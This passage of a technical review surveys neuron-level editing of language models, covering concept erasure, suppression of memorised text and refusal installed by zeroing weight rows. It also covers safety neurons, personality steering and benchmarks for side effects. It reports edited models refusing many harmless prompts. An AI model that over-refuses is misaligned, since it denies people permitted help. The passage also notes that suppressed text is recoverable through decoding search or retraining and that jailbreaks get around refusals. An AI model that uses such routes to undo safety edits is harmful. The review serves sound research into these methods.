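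*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole concepts, such as Harry Potter or uranium. Its method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder trained on an MLP layer's outputs. Because those outputs are weighted sums of the neurons' output vectors, the autoencoder can also break down the output vectors into features. PISCES finds the features that promote words related to the concept, makes them negative in the output vectors that contain them most strongly, and rebuilds those vectors.

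On Gemma 2 2B, PISCES reduced accuracy on questions about the erased concepts to 14.3% of its original level, compared with 21.8% for RMU, a fine-tuning method that disturbs the model's activations on unwanted subjects. PISCES also kept more accuracy on similar subjects (84.1% vs. 77.2%). *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retested both methods on eight concepts and found a smaller difference in erasure. Accuracy on open-ended questions was 6.5% with PISCES and 8.2% with RMU on Gemma, and 5.3% and 4.8% respectively on Llama 3.1 8B.

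| Method | Target | Change to each chosen neuron |
|---|---|---|
| DEPN | Private names, numbers or sentences | Sets the activation to zero |
| REVS | Rare tokens in a private string | Lowers the token's rank in the output vector |
| PISCES | A whole concept | Reverses the concept's learned features in the output vector |
| Output Vector Editing | One passage after a known prompt | Lowers the token's score in the output vector in one calculation |

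### How Output Vector Editing works

Output Vector Editing, the method by Hakimi and colleagues, is closest to REVS. Suppose a model completes "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" with the rest of the sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, and the editor wants to suppress the next token, "single". The method first chooses neurons in two stages:

1. It multiplies each MLP layer's output by the unembedding and divides the score of "single" by the layer's highest token score. It keeps up to five layers where this ratio exceeds 0.2.
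2. In each of these layers, it takes the five neurons whose contributions are closest to the residual stream after the layer. It discards any neuron whose output vector does not place "single" among its 50 highest-scoring or 50 lowest-scoring tokens. The lowest-scoring tokens count because a gated neuron with a negative activation promotes them.

Next, the method sets a target score for each neuron. If the neuron has a positive activation and gives "single" a score of 0.5, the target is −20 times that score, or −10. The requested change, δ, is therefore −10.5.

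Ideally, the scores of all other tokens would stay the same. Let u be the unembedding vector of "single", and let W_U be the matrix whose columns are the unembedding vectors of all tokens. Adding Δv to the output vector changes the token scores by W_UᵀΔv. The method looks for the Δv that brings these changes closest to δ for "single" and zero for everything else:

minimise ‖W_UᵀΔv − δe‖²

Here e has a 1 in the position for "single" and zeros elsewhere. Setting the derivative to zero gives W_U W_UᵀΔv = δu, so:

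Δv = δ(W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹u

The inverse matrix has a similar role to C⁻¹ in ROME, but it shifts the update away from directions that affect many other tokens.

The edit achieves only a fraction c of the requested change:

c = uᵀ(W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹u

An output vector in OLMo-7B has 4,096 numbers but determines scores for 50,304 tokens, so the method can't adjust each score independently. When it targets one token, that token's score changes by only a fraction c of the requested amount. These fractions add up to 4,096 across all the tokens and so average about 8%, which is why the requested change is so large. If a neuron originally promoted "single", the edit multiplies its direct contribution to that token by 1 − 21c. When c is 8%, the contribution reverses to −0.68 times its original size. When c is 3%, the neuron still promotes "single", at 37% of its original strength.

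This fraction helps explain which passages remain recoverable after editing. Among passages edited at one position, all 28 with a median fraction below 5% remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 with a median fraction of at least 20%.

An edit can also interrupt the passage at a later word. Hakimi and colleagues exclude common function words, punctuation and single letters. For every other position, they divide the expected fall in the token's score by the size of the weight change. They edit the position with the highest ratio, recalculate the ratios for the remaining positions on the edited model, and repeat until they have made a fixed number of updates, each of which changes one neuron's output vector.

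The choice of position matters a lot. Hakimi and colleagues edited a single position per passage with at most five updates. After the edit, 50% of passages were still recoverable when they chose the best-scoring position, 64% when they chose the first eligible one and 81% when they chose the rarest token. Rare tokens tend to have small fractions. By contrast, Ashuach and colleagues had found that rare tokens worked best for REVS, probably because REVS keeps adjusting the vector until the token's rank is low enough.

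### The test on 634 passages

Hakimi and colleagues searched ten million sentences from OLMo-7B's training data for memorised text. They found 6,831 candidate passages, each 20 tokens long, that the model largely predicted when given the correct preceding token at every step. But the model closely reproduced only 634 of them when it had to generate the whole passage from the prompt.

After each edit, they generated 21 continuations using several decoding methods, including random sampling. They counted a passage as recoverable if any continuation came close to the original wording. To measure side effects, they tested the model on other sentences in which the next token was one of the edited tokens. These same-target controls included only tokens that the model predicted correctly before the edit, and damage is the share it got wrong afterwards.

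| Method | Updates per passage | Passages still recoverable | Same-target damage | Change on random text (KL × 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing, one position | 2.8 | 63.56% | 7.11% | 0.27 |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 5 updates | 5.0 | 24.45% | 19.31% | 0.43 |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 20 updates | 19.4 | 2.05% | 53.34% | 2.32 |
| REVS | 376.0 | 32.02% | 4.06% | 0.08 |
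| Zeroing the neurons chosen for 5 updates | 5.0 | 71.92% | 4.65% | 1.50 |
| Random neurons, up to 5 updates | 5.0 | 100% | 0.06% | 0.00 |

Output Vector Editing with at most five updates left fewer passages recoverable than REVS with about 376. REVS did slightly better when the model always chose its most probable next token. The model then still reproduced 12.62% of passages after REVS and 14.51% after Output Vector Editing, but other decoding methods got around the REVS edits more easily. When Hakimi and colleagues increased the number of continuations from 21 to 76 on a sample of 100 passages, the recoverable share rose from 28% to 42% for REVS and from 25% to 29% for five-update Output Vector Editing.

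The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Hakimi and colleagues used 240 of the 634 passages while developing their method. They ran REVS with mostly fixed settings and applied it at only one position per passage, although it normally edits two rare tokens.

Editing random neurons worked so badly partly because the editing rule scales each change to the neuron's existing score for the token, which is usually small for a random neuron.

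### Damage to the same words elsewhere

Editing had side effects that showed up in the same-target controls but not in general benchmarks. After edits of up to five updates, average accuracy on three benchmarks of common sense, science and factual questions changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. Yet the model got 19.31% of the control predictions wrong. Hakimi and colleagues had chosen the contexts where the original model was most confident, so these were not borderline predictions.

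In one severe case, an edit for an unrelated passage reduced the probability of "de" after "Mishcon" from 93% to almost zero in a list of law firms that should have continued with Mishcon de Reya. The edit lowers the score of "de" whenever the neuron has a similar activation, whether or not the model is reciting the passage. About 91% of the five-update method's changes were in OLMo-7B's last eight layers, which leaves few later layers to compensate.

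Rewriting a neuron concentrates the harm on one token, while zeroing spreads it over all of the neuron's output. With the same neurons, rewriting suppressed far more passages than zeroing but caused about four times as much damage to the same words. Zeroing changed predictions on random text more, as we would expect if those neurons also had other roles.

A fairer comparison would use methods that suppress equally well. The closest available match is one-position editing, which left 63.56% of passages recoverable, and zeroing the five-update neurons, which left 71.92%. One-position editing again did more damage to the same words (7.11% vs. 4.65%) but changed random text less than a fifth as much. The better choice therefore depends on whether the editor cares more about damage to the suppressed words or to the rest of the model's behaviour.

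### Many edits and other models

Hakimi and colleagues restored the original weights after each of the 634 edits. In a separate experiment, they made 100 edits to OLMo-7B without restoring the weights, testing three different orders. With up to five updates per passage, perplexity rose from 16.59 by only 1.30 after 50 edits. After 100 edits, it had risen by 52.88 on average, but the increase ranged from 1.51 to 107.65 depending on the order. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.10.

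As with factual edits, changing fewer neurons did not make the total change to the weights smaller. After 100 edits, it was about four times as large as with REVS. Only 3.7% of the passages were still recoverable, compared with 26% for REVS, but damage to the model may have caused some of this loss. In the order that did the least damage, 9% of passages stayed recoverable, compared with only 1% in the other two orders.

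Output Vector Editing also lost its advantage over REVS on three other models. With up to five updates, it did no more same-target damage than REVS on these models, but with up to 20 updates it did more on SmolLM-360M (8.2% vs. 5.6%) and Llama 2 7B (16.0% vs. 12.4%).

| Model | Recoverable, up to 5 updates | Recoverable, up to 20 updates | Recoverable, REVS | Damage, up to 5 updates | Damage, REVS |
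|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 90.2% | 84.4% | 36.1% | 3.7% | 9.2% |
| SmolLM-360M | 72.7% | 65.3% | 14.0% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.7% | 18.0% | 14.0% | 4.3% | 12.4% |

The size of the models' vectors may be part of the explanation. Each output vector has 2,048 numbers in OLMo-1B and 960 in SmolLM-360M, but both models have vocabularies of around 50,000 tokens. On average, an edit can therefore achieve only about 4% of the requested change in OLMo-1B and 2% in SmolLM-360M, which is too little to reverse a neuron's contribution.

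This does not explain the results for Llama 2, where the average fraction is about 13%. REVS seems to have suppressed passages there partly by damaging the model, since a single request raised perplexity to about 2.4 times its original value on average. Some of REVS's rank settings exceeded the size of Llama 2's vocabulary. With adjusted settings, 21.3% of passages stayed recoverable and much of the damage remained.

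### Suppressed text may still be in the model

Hakimi and colleagues do not claim that their edits remove the underlying information. Changing one word can make the model generate different text, even if it could still predict the rest of the passage. In one example, a variant of the method made the model stop immediately instead of reciting a passage from *Paradise Lost*, but a search over several likely continuations recovered all 20 tokens.

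Further training can also bring suppressed text back. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained edited models directly on a suppressed secret, and they produced it again after one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the training text need not contain the forgotten content. In models that had unlearned facts through fine-tuning, training on harmless sentences with a similar structure restored the forgotten keywords more effectively than training on text about the same topic.

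## Can editing chosen neurons change refusal or personality?

Researchers have made models refuse harmful requests more often, or express a personality trait more strongly, by changing a small percentage of their neurons or weight rows. In the most careful experiment on refusal, the choice of rows mattered a great deal, but the edited model lost around half of its accuracy on school maths problems and refused many harmless requests that only looked dangerous. For personality, a detailed prompt worked about as well as changing neurons.

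### How a behaviour differs from a fact

A factual edit replaces one known answer with another, so a researcher can check whether the model now gives the new answer, such as "Los Angeles". But a model can refuse in hundreds of ways, so researchers usually rely on a classifier or a second language model to recognise refusals.

A behaviour such as refusal also appears across many prompts that share no subject. ROME identifies a fact by the key at the subject's last token, but harmful requests have no such token in common. An edit to refusal has to work on requests that nobody listed in advance. It also shouldn't change how the model responds to similar but harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

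Finally, many neurons may support the same behaviour, as in the earlier example where 50 neurons each slightly favoured "Dublin". Zeroing any 21 of them would change the answer, so two selectors could choose entirely different groups and both edits would succeed.

### Does a selector find the rows that matter?

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested selectors by zeroing the weight rows each one selected, without further training. The candidates included rows from every attention and MLP matrix. In a gated MLP layer, each neuron has one row in each of the two input matrices. Zeroing either row makes one factor of the neuron's activation zero, which has the same effect as permanently zeroing the neuron. Zeroing a row of the down-projection instead stops the whole layer from writing to one coordinate of the residual stream.

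The first test checked how well each selector ranks rows by general importance. The researchers used each selector to rank all the rows in a model, zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% and measured perplexity. They then restored the model and did the same with the highest-ranked 30%. If a selector is good, zeroing its lowest-ranked rows should do little damage and zeroing its highest-ranked rows should do a lot. They also checked whether each selector ranked the rows similarly when using 8 texts instead of 128.

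The table shows the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which had a perplexity of 10.6 before any rows were zeroed. Wanda, a method from network pruning, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. The consensus selector averages the ranks from integrated gradients and LRP.

| Selector | Agreement between rankings from 8 and 128 texts (1 = identical) | Perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% |
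|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Random rows | – | 762,286 |

Wanda and mean activation produced the two most stable rankings, but both were badly wrong. Zeroing the rows they ranked as unimportant destroyed the model, while zeroing those chosen by the less stable attribution methods (integrated gradients, LRP and their consensus) did far less damage. Stability only means that a selector repeats its ranking, not that the ranking is correct. For example, ranking rows by their position in the model file would be perfectly stable but would not measure their importance.

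Even with the best selector, zeroing 30% of the rows raised perplexity to 66, about six times the original. Zeroing only the rows that both integrated gradients and LRP ranked in the bottom 30% barely changed perplexity (10.7). This set is probably smaller, because the two rankings overlap only partly, but the result suggests that agreement between selectors is a useful sign that a row is safe to remove.

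Zeroing the highest-ranked 30% is less informative because it ruined the model with every selector, including random choice, raising perplexity above 600,000.

### Installing refusal by zeroing rows

A row can matter for language in general without affecting refusal, so Eswar and colleagues ran a second test on models trained to follow instructions. They looked for rows that push these models towards complying with harmful requests, using 64 harmful requests matched with 64 harmless ones.

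1. For each request, they compared the scores of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", with those of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure".
2. They used integrated gradients or LRP to estimate how strongly each row favoured compliance. They averaged the results separately for harmful and harmless requests and converted them to percentile ranks within each layer.
3. They gave each row the score Sᵢ = hᵢ − bᵢ − λgᵢ. Here hᵢ is its rank on harmful requests, bᵢ its rank on harmless ones and gᵢ its rank for importance on ordinary text. The constant λ sets how strongly to protect ordinary text.
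4. They zeroed the rows with the highest scores.

For example, a row with ranks of 0.95 on harmful requests, 0.40 on harmless ones and 0.20 on ordinary text scores 0.45 when λ is 0.5. If its rank on harmless requests were also 0.95, it would score −0.10, because it would favour compliance with any request. The score is contrastive, like those described earlier, but it also penalises rows that are important for ordinary text.

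The unedited model can already refuse, and zeroing these rows removes part of what outweighs refusal rather than adding a new response. For hate and crime, Eswar and colleagues zeroed between 0.5% and 2% of the rows. Before the edit, LLaMA-3.1-8B refused 48.8% of the harmful prompts about hate.

| Selector | Hate prompts refused | Crime prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused (hate, crime) |
|---|---|---|---|
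| LRP | 82.4% | 90.8% | 0.4%, 0.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 84.4% | 83.8% | 1.6%, 8.0% |
| Consensus | 84.6% | 94.8% | 0.2%, 0.8% |
| Random rows | 38.4% | 29.8% | 0.2%, 0.0% |

The three attribution selectors raised refusal to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Choosing rows by mean activation failed here too, making the model refuse less often than before. The successful selectors' rates are somewhat optimistic because each is the best of 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows zeroed.

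The choice of rows within a layer matters. To check whether the attribution methods had only found the right layers, Eswar and colleagues zeroed as many random rows in each layer as LRP had chosen there. The model then refused only 27.4% of hate prompts and 26.4% of crime prompts, compared with 81.4% and 92.6% when they zeroed the rows LRP had chosen. (They scored LRP again for this comparison, so its figures differ slightly from those in the table.) The tests of FiNE lacked this layer-matched control.

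The size of the gap is harder to interpret because the random controls probably also damaged the model more. LRP's rows were chosen with a penalty for importance on ordinary text, while the random rows were not. In a related test, zeroing a random 2% of rows raised perplexity to 32, compared with 13 for LRP's 2%. The problem is worse for medical and legal prompts, for which the researchers zeroed 10% of the rows. The controls refused less than 1% of those prompts, but a model that has lost a random 10% of its rows may no longer write coherent answers at all. A fairer control would zero random rows that matter as little for ordinary text as LRP's do.

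Another doubt is that Eswar and colleagues chose rows by their effect on the opening words of a refusal, then counted refusals with a single classifier that is sensitive to such words. The classifier might count a harmful answer as a refusal because it opens with "Unfortunately". The attribution edits also produced refusal rates of 76% to 98% on hate and crime prompts from a separate benchmark, SorryBench, which makes it less likely that the edits work on only one set of prompts. However, the researchers acknowledge that the definitive check would be a different kind of judge.

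### What the installed refusal costs

The hate and crime edits lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 22 to 34 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 51%. The corresponding edits to random rows lowered it even more (by 43 and 50 points), so much of the loss seems to come from zeroing rows at all, rather than from making the model refuse. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by only 6 to 9 points.

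The edited models also refused too many harmless prompts. The unedited model refused about 30% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as chemistry questions with provocative wording. After edits with the attribution selectors, it refused 57% to 88%, depending on the selector and the type of harm. The matched harmless prompts in the main test were evidently much easier to tell apart from harmful ones. On harder cases, the edit seems to have made the model more sensitive to how dangerous a request looks, but not much better at detecting whether it is dangerous.

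It was harder to make the model refuse medical and legal requests. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed 10% of the rows, chosen by LRP, the model refused 74% of the medical prompts and 48% of the legal ones, but it could no longer solve any of the maths problems and its MMLU accuracy fell by 45 points. Few rows had a strong contrastive score for these subjects, so the researchers had to include many weaker ones.

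### Different rows can install the same behaviour

LRP and integrated gradients chose mostly different rows, yet editing either set installed refusal. Of all the rows that at least one method placed in its top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in the top 1% for both, across all four models and all five types of harm. This overlap is about ten times what random choice would produce, so the methods share some signal.

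LRP and integrated gradients also chose rows at different depths. For hate prompts on LLaMA-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's rows were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of integrated gradients' rows were in the first third. Integrated gradients produced more refusals than LRP in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller LLaMA models, but on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each method produced more in the same number of comparisons.

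Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, so many different groups of rows can install it. Their edits show that certain rows are sufficient to change the behaviour, but not that those rows are necessary for it or form a unique refusal mechanism. This agrees with the evidence on facts, where an edit can succeed in a different place from where the information is stored. Redundancy is useful for editing because some of the groups that work may do less damage than others. The selectors tested so far don't search directly for the least damaging group, apart from the penalty for ordinary text.

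### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons whose activations change during safety training. They trained Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B to follow instructions, then to prefer harmless answers. Their training method only rescales activations, so every neuron kept the same output vector. They ran each model from before and after the harmlessness training on the same replies, and scored each neuron by the root mean square of the difference between its activations in the two versions.

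To test the highest-scoring neurons, the researchers ran the two versions of the model side by side. Before the less safe version generated each token, they replaced the chosen neurons' activations with those from the safety-trained version. Doing this for 20,000 neurons, or between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, restored over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance. Replacing the activations of an equal number of random neurons in each layer had no effect. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, the NeurIPS 2025 version of the study, reports the same main result.

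The 90% figure is slightly too high for Gemma. Chen and colleagues measured safety with a score that is lower for safer replies. On their main benchmark, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −12.6 with the replaced activations and −13.6 after full safety training. The neurons therefore account for 81% of the improvement in Gemma, compared with 97% in Mistral and all of it in Llama 2. Perplexity rose by at most 0.1 in each model.

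The top safety neurons would be difficult to find from their output vectors, which in Llama 2 promote food words, conjunctions or closing brackets, not tokens related to safety. FiNE's selector, which ranks neurons by how much they directly promote the answer, would probably miss these neurons. They may act through later layers, but Chen and colleagues did not work out how.

They found that safety and helpfulness depend on many of the same neurons. They trained another version of each model to prefer helpful answers and identified the neurons that changed most, about 15,000 of which were also safety neurons. Then they swapped the activations of these shared neurons between the two versions. In Llama 2, giving the safety-trained model the helpfulness activations raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 but worsened its safety score by 9.7. The reverse swap improved safety by 12.9 and reduced helpfulness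 by 3.5. The other two models showed the same trade-off.

Zeroing such a neuron is a crude way to change behaviour because safety and helpfulness require different activations from it. The overlap may also help explain why installing refusal makes models turn down harmless requests, although Eswar and colleagues selected weight rows differently and may not have changed the same neurons.

Replacing activations is useful for testing neurons, but it isn't a practical way to make a model safer because it requires a safety-trained version of the same model, and anyone who has that version could use it instead.

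### Training only the safety neurons

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a permanent edit called SN-Tune. They defined a neuron as a single row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention layers. They selected the neurons whose removal changed a layer's output by more than a set threshold on every harmful request they tried. They then trained only those weights, about 0.5% of the model, on 50 examples of refusals.

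The table compares SN-Tune with circuit-breaker training, a method that aims to interrupt harmful outputs. It shows how often harmful requests succeeded, averaged over direct requests and three types of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

| Model | Before training | Circuit breakers | SN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 93.5% | 5.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
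| Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 10.0% | 4.5% |

SN-Tune did slightly better than circuit breakers in all three models and took two to four minutes instead of 23 to 43. It also avoided the loss of maths ability seen in the experiments by Eswar and colleagues, and Llama 3's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 63.2% to 69.6%. SN-Tune probably avoided the loss because it makes small changes to the selected weights, while zeroing a row removes everything it contributes.

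But these results don't show that the choice of weights mattered, because Zhao and colleagues did not train an equal number of random rows on the same 50 examples. Their selector also doesn't compare harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may choose weights that are important for almost any text.

The main experiments don't test for over-refusal either, and a broken model can score well on the harmfulness measure. When Zhao and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 for ten passes through the data instead of one, harmful requests never succeeded, but the model's general ability score also fell to zero.

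The safety gains only partly survived further training. After Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on maths problems, 41% of harmful requests succeeded. Applying SN-Tune before the maths training lowered this to 38%, and a variant that avoided weights important for ordinary Wikipedia text lowered it to 26%. Separating the weights for safety from those for general use therefore helped, but too few were separate to keep the model fully safe.

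Zhao and colleagues found 77% of Llama 2's safety neurons in attention layers. In the audit of LLaMA-3.1-8B, 78% of LRP's top rows were in the two MLP input matrices. The models and selection methods differ, so these results don't contradict each other, but they are another reason not to treat one selected group as the place where a model stores refusal. The selected weights also varied between languages, typically overlapping by less than 30%, so an edit based on English requests may work less well in Thai or Vietnamese.

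### Applying fact editors to ethical conduct

*Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies standard editing methods to behaviour without choosing neurons. It treats a situation as the subject of an edit and the desired conduct as the object. One prompt asks, "How would you behave when discussing group project contributions?" The target answer is to share one's own contributions and give teammates credit for theirs. Other edits change how the model judges an action rather than what it does.

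The researchers tested ROME and a restricted form of fine-tuning against a prompt that states the desired answer. On open models, ROME and fine-tuning generally changed the target behaviour more reliably than the prompt did. Both methods could make conduct better or worse.

A single edit could also shift the model's answers to moral questions about other situations. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that editing can change a model's overall moral alignment. It is a failure of locality by the usual definition of model editing, and their own formal objective requires all other outputs to stay the same. Whether the spread is desirable depends on the purpose of the edit. Someone who wants a model to be fair to teammates would probably want it to be fair to neighbours too, but wouldn't want the edit to alter its view of euthanasia. To measure precision, a behavioural benchmark would need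 one list of situations where the answer should change and another of situations where it should not.

Huang and colleagues report that editing had almost no effect on general ability, but one of their measurements looks unreliable and could easily have missed real damage. They report that Llama 3 8B scored 99.6% on GSM8K before editing, while another study measured 75.4% for the same model.

### Personality

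*DPN-LE* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the study with the lower figure, examined the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers first tested NPTI, an earlier method that changes the activations of about 20,000 neurons per trait. NPTI reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 16 percentage points when strengthening a trait and 41 points when weakening one.

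Their own method, DPN-LE, uses about 1,400 neurons. For each trait, Zheng and colleagues gave the model 1,000 questions, once with a description of a person high in the trait and once with a description of a person low in it. They recorded each neuron's activation at the end of the prompt and calculated two numbers:

- sᵢ is the neuron's average activation on the high-trait prompts minus its average on the low-trait ones.
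- dᵢ is sᵢ divided by the neuron's standard deviation, averaged over the two groups. This is a common measure of effect size called Cohen's d.

DPN-LE selects neurons for which |dᵢ| exceeds 0.8 and |sᵢ| is in the top 0.5%. While the model runs, the method adds γsᵢ to each selected neuron's activation to strengthen the trait, or subtracts it to weaken the trait, where γ sets the strength of the intervention.

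The size threshold determines nearly all of the neuron selection. In the noisiest cases examined, the effect-size test removed only 1% to 4% of the neurons that had passed the threshold. In the first edited layer, between 21% and 40% of neurons passed the effect-size test, depending on the trait. Thousands of neurons therefore distinguish the two kinds of prompt, although some may respond to the words in the descriptions rather than to personality.

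DPN-LE is also closer to ordinary steering than its name suggests. Adding γsᵢ to each chosen activation adds the same vector to the layer's output at every token:

γ Σᵢ sᵢvᵢ

If the sum included every neuron in the layer, this would be γ times the average difference between the layer's outputs on the two kinds of prompt, which is a standard steering vector. DPN-LE keeps only the terms for the neurons with the largest activation differences. Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with the full vector or with randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell whether selecting neurons helps.

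The method was compared with prompts and other interventions on Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 10 for how strongly they expressed each trait and for fluency. The scores for NPTI and for PAS, which steers attention heads, come from earlier work.

| Method | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt ("you are an extraverted person") | 8.69 | 9.83 |
| Detailed prompt | 9.35 | 9.90 |
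| PAS | 6.93 | 9.94 |
| NPTI | 9.43 | 9.86 |
| DPN-LE | 9.11 | 9.08 |

DPN-LE's advantage over prompting depends on the model. The detailed prompt beat DPN-LE on both measures and nearly matched NPTI, but on Qwen2.5-7B, DPN-LE had a trait score of 8.89, compared with 8.44 for the short prompt and 8.19 for the detailed one.

DPN-LE reduced maths accuracy less than NPTI did, by an average of 10 points when strengthening traits and 5 when weakening them. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, it reduced accuracy slightly more than NPTI did (6 and 8 points, compared with 5 and 6). A variant that gives less weight to some neurons reduced maths accuracy much less than NPTI did (7 and 6 points, compared with 16 and 41) and TriviaQA accuracy slightly less.

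DPN-LE reached the 9.11 in the table with the intervention strength, γ, tuned separately for each trait. But Zheng and colleagues measured general ability with γ set to 0.8, where DPN-LE's average trait score was only 8.02, lower than the short prompt's. They also did not measure how much the prompts reduced maths or factual accuracy, so their results don't show that intervening on neurons preserves more ability than describing the desired personality in a prompt.

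## How are the expected side effects of an edit measured?

Researchers usually check for side effects by asking an edited model questions whose answers should stay the same or change in a predictable way. Several studies have found that common versions of these tests miss serious damage, so a high locality score can be weak evidence that an edit was precise.

### Side effects by distance from the edit

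One edit in the CounterFact benchmark changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English. The edit could have side effects on anything from the model's recall of other facts about Darrieux to its ability to do arithmetic.

| What might change | Example question | What the test catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other facts about the same subject | Where was Danielle Darrieux born? | Edits that change the model's whole picture of her | Damage to facts about anyone else |
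| Facts about similar subjects | What was Montesquieu's native language? | The new answer spreading to other French speakers | In some versions, any wrong answer other than "English" |
| Logical consequences | What is the native language of the star of *The Earrings of Madame de…*? | Edits that change one answer but not what follows from it | Consequences that take many steps to reach |
| Unrelated text | What is the next word in an article about glaciers? | Widespread damage to the model's predictions | Severe damage in rare contexts |
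| General abilities | How much do six pencils cost at 40 cents each? | Lost skills | Damage to a few facts or words |

People decide which facts count as closely related, but the model may organise them differently. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that side effects occur mainly among facts that are close in the model's internal representations. Editing one fact could therefore affect another that looks unrelated to a person, and a list of questions sorted by topic would miss this side effect.

 

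Two facts that look unrelated to a person could be close together in the model, so questions sorted by topic would miss the damage that editing one does to the other.

### Mentioning the edit in the prompt

CounterFact checks for side effects by asking about subjects similar to the edited one, without mentioning the edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* that these questions miss many side effects. For example, after a ROME edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome in GPT-2 Medium, the model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre.

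The CounterFact+ benchmark puts the edited fact before each question. For example, a prompt states that Darrieux's mother tongue is English, then continues with "The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English".

| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 71% | 38% |
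| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuning one layer | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The score of unedited GPT-J falls 20 points from CounterFact to CounterFact+, probably because the prompt has just mentioned the wrong answer, so editing doesn't cause the whole fall. The fall is 46 points after editing with ROME, 42 with MEMIT and 25 with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has the lowest or joint lowest score of the three methods on CounterFact and the highest on CounterFact+.

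The result fits ROME's dependence on the subject's name. Once a prompt mentions Darrieux, attention can probably carry the new answer to the question about Montesquieu. A neuron-level edit has a different trigger, so naming the subject may not be the hardest test for it. A closer equivalent would put text that strongly activates the edited neurons before each question.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence over all tokens, because an edit can promote related words such as "Vatican" as well as "Rome". For ROME on GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as high on CounterFact+ as on CounterFact. The printed values seem too small. With a divergence of 0.000018, a token's probability could change by at most 0.3 percentage points on average, but the average gap between the correct and new answers changed by 23 points. The code may have averaged over the vocabulary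 instead of summing, which would not affect comparisons between methods on the same model.

### Testing the consequences

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the source of the WikiData-counterfact questions used to test FiNE. One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Type of question | Example | Correct answer after the edit |
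|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince |
| Two steps, through the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession |
| Two steps, through the subject | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Alias | Who is the sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | Nicholas Carminowe |
| Preservation | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson |
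| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same as before |

Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for 54 relations to decide which facts should change after an edit. For example, changing a person's mother in the model can also change who their siblings and aunts should be. The researchers treated the subject's remaining relations as facts that the edit should preserve.

The evaluation included only edits that had worked and questions that the unedited model could answer. The edited model generated up to 20 tokens for each question, and its answer counted as correct if it contained any name for the correct answer. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered 27% of the logical generalisation questions, 38% of each type of two-step question, and 38% of the relation specificity questions. Alias questions were much easier, with at least 87% answered correctly in every setting.

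In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA 7B, the model gave the old answer only 20.5% of the time. It avoided answering in 45% of cases, with phrases such as "a mystery", and wrote something wrong or unrelated in the other 34.5%. On GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen facts but 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, which tend to have more consequences.

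RippleEdits tests only facts within two steps of the edit, and *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance generally falls as questions need more steps. RippleEdits also doesn't test effects on distant facts, such as whether changing the capital of France alters the model's answer about Poland's population.

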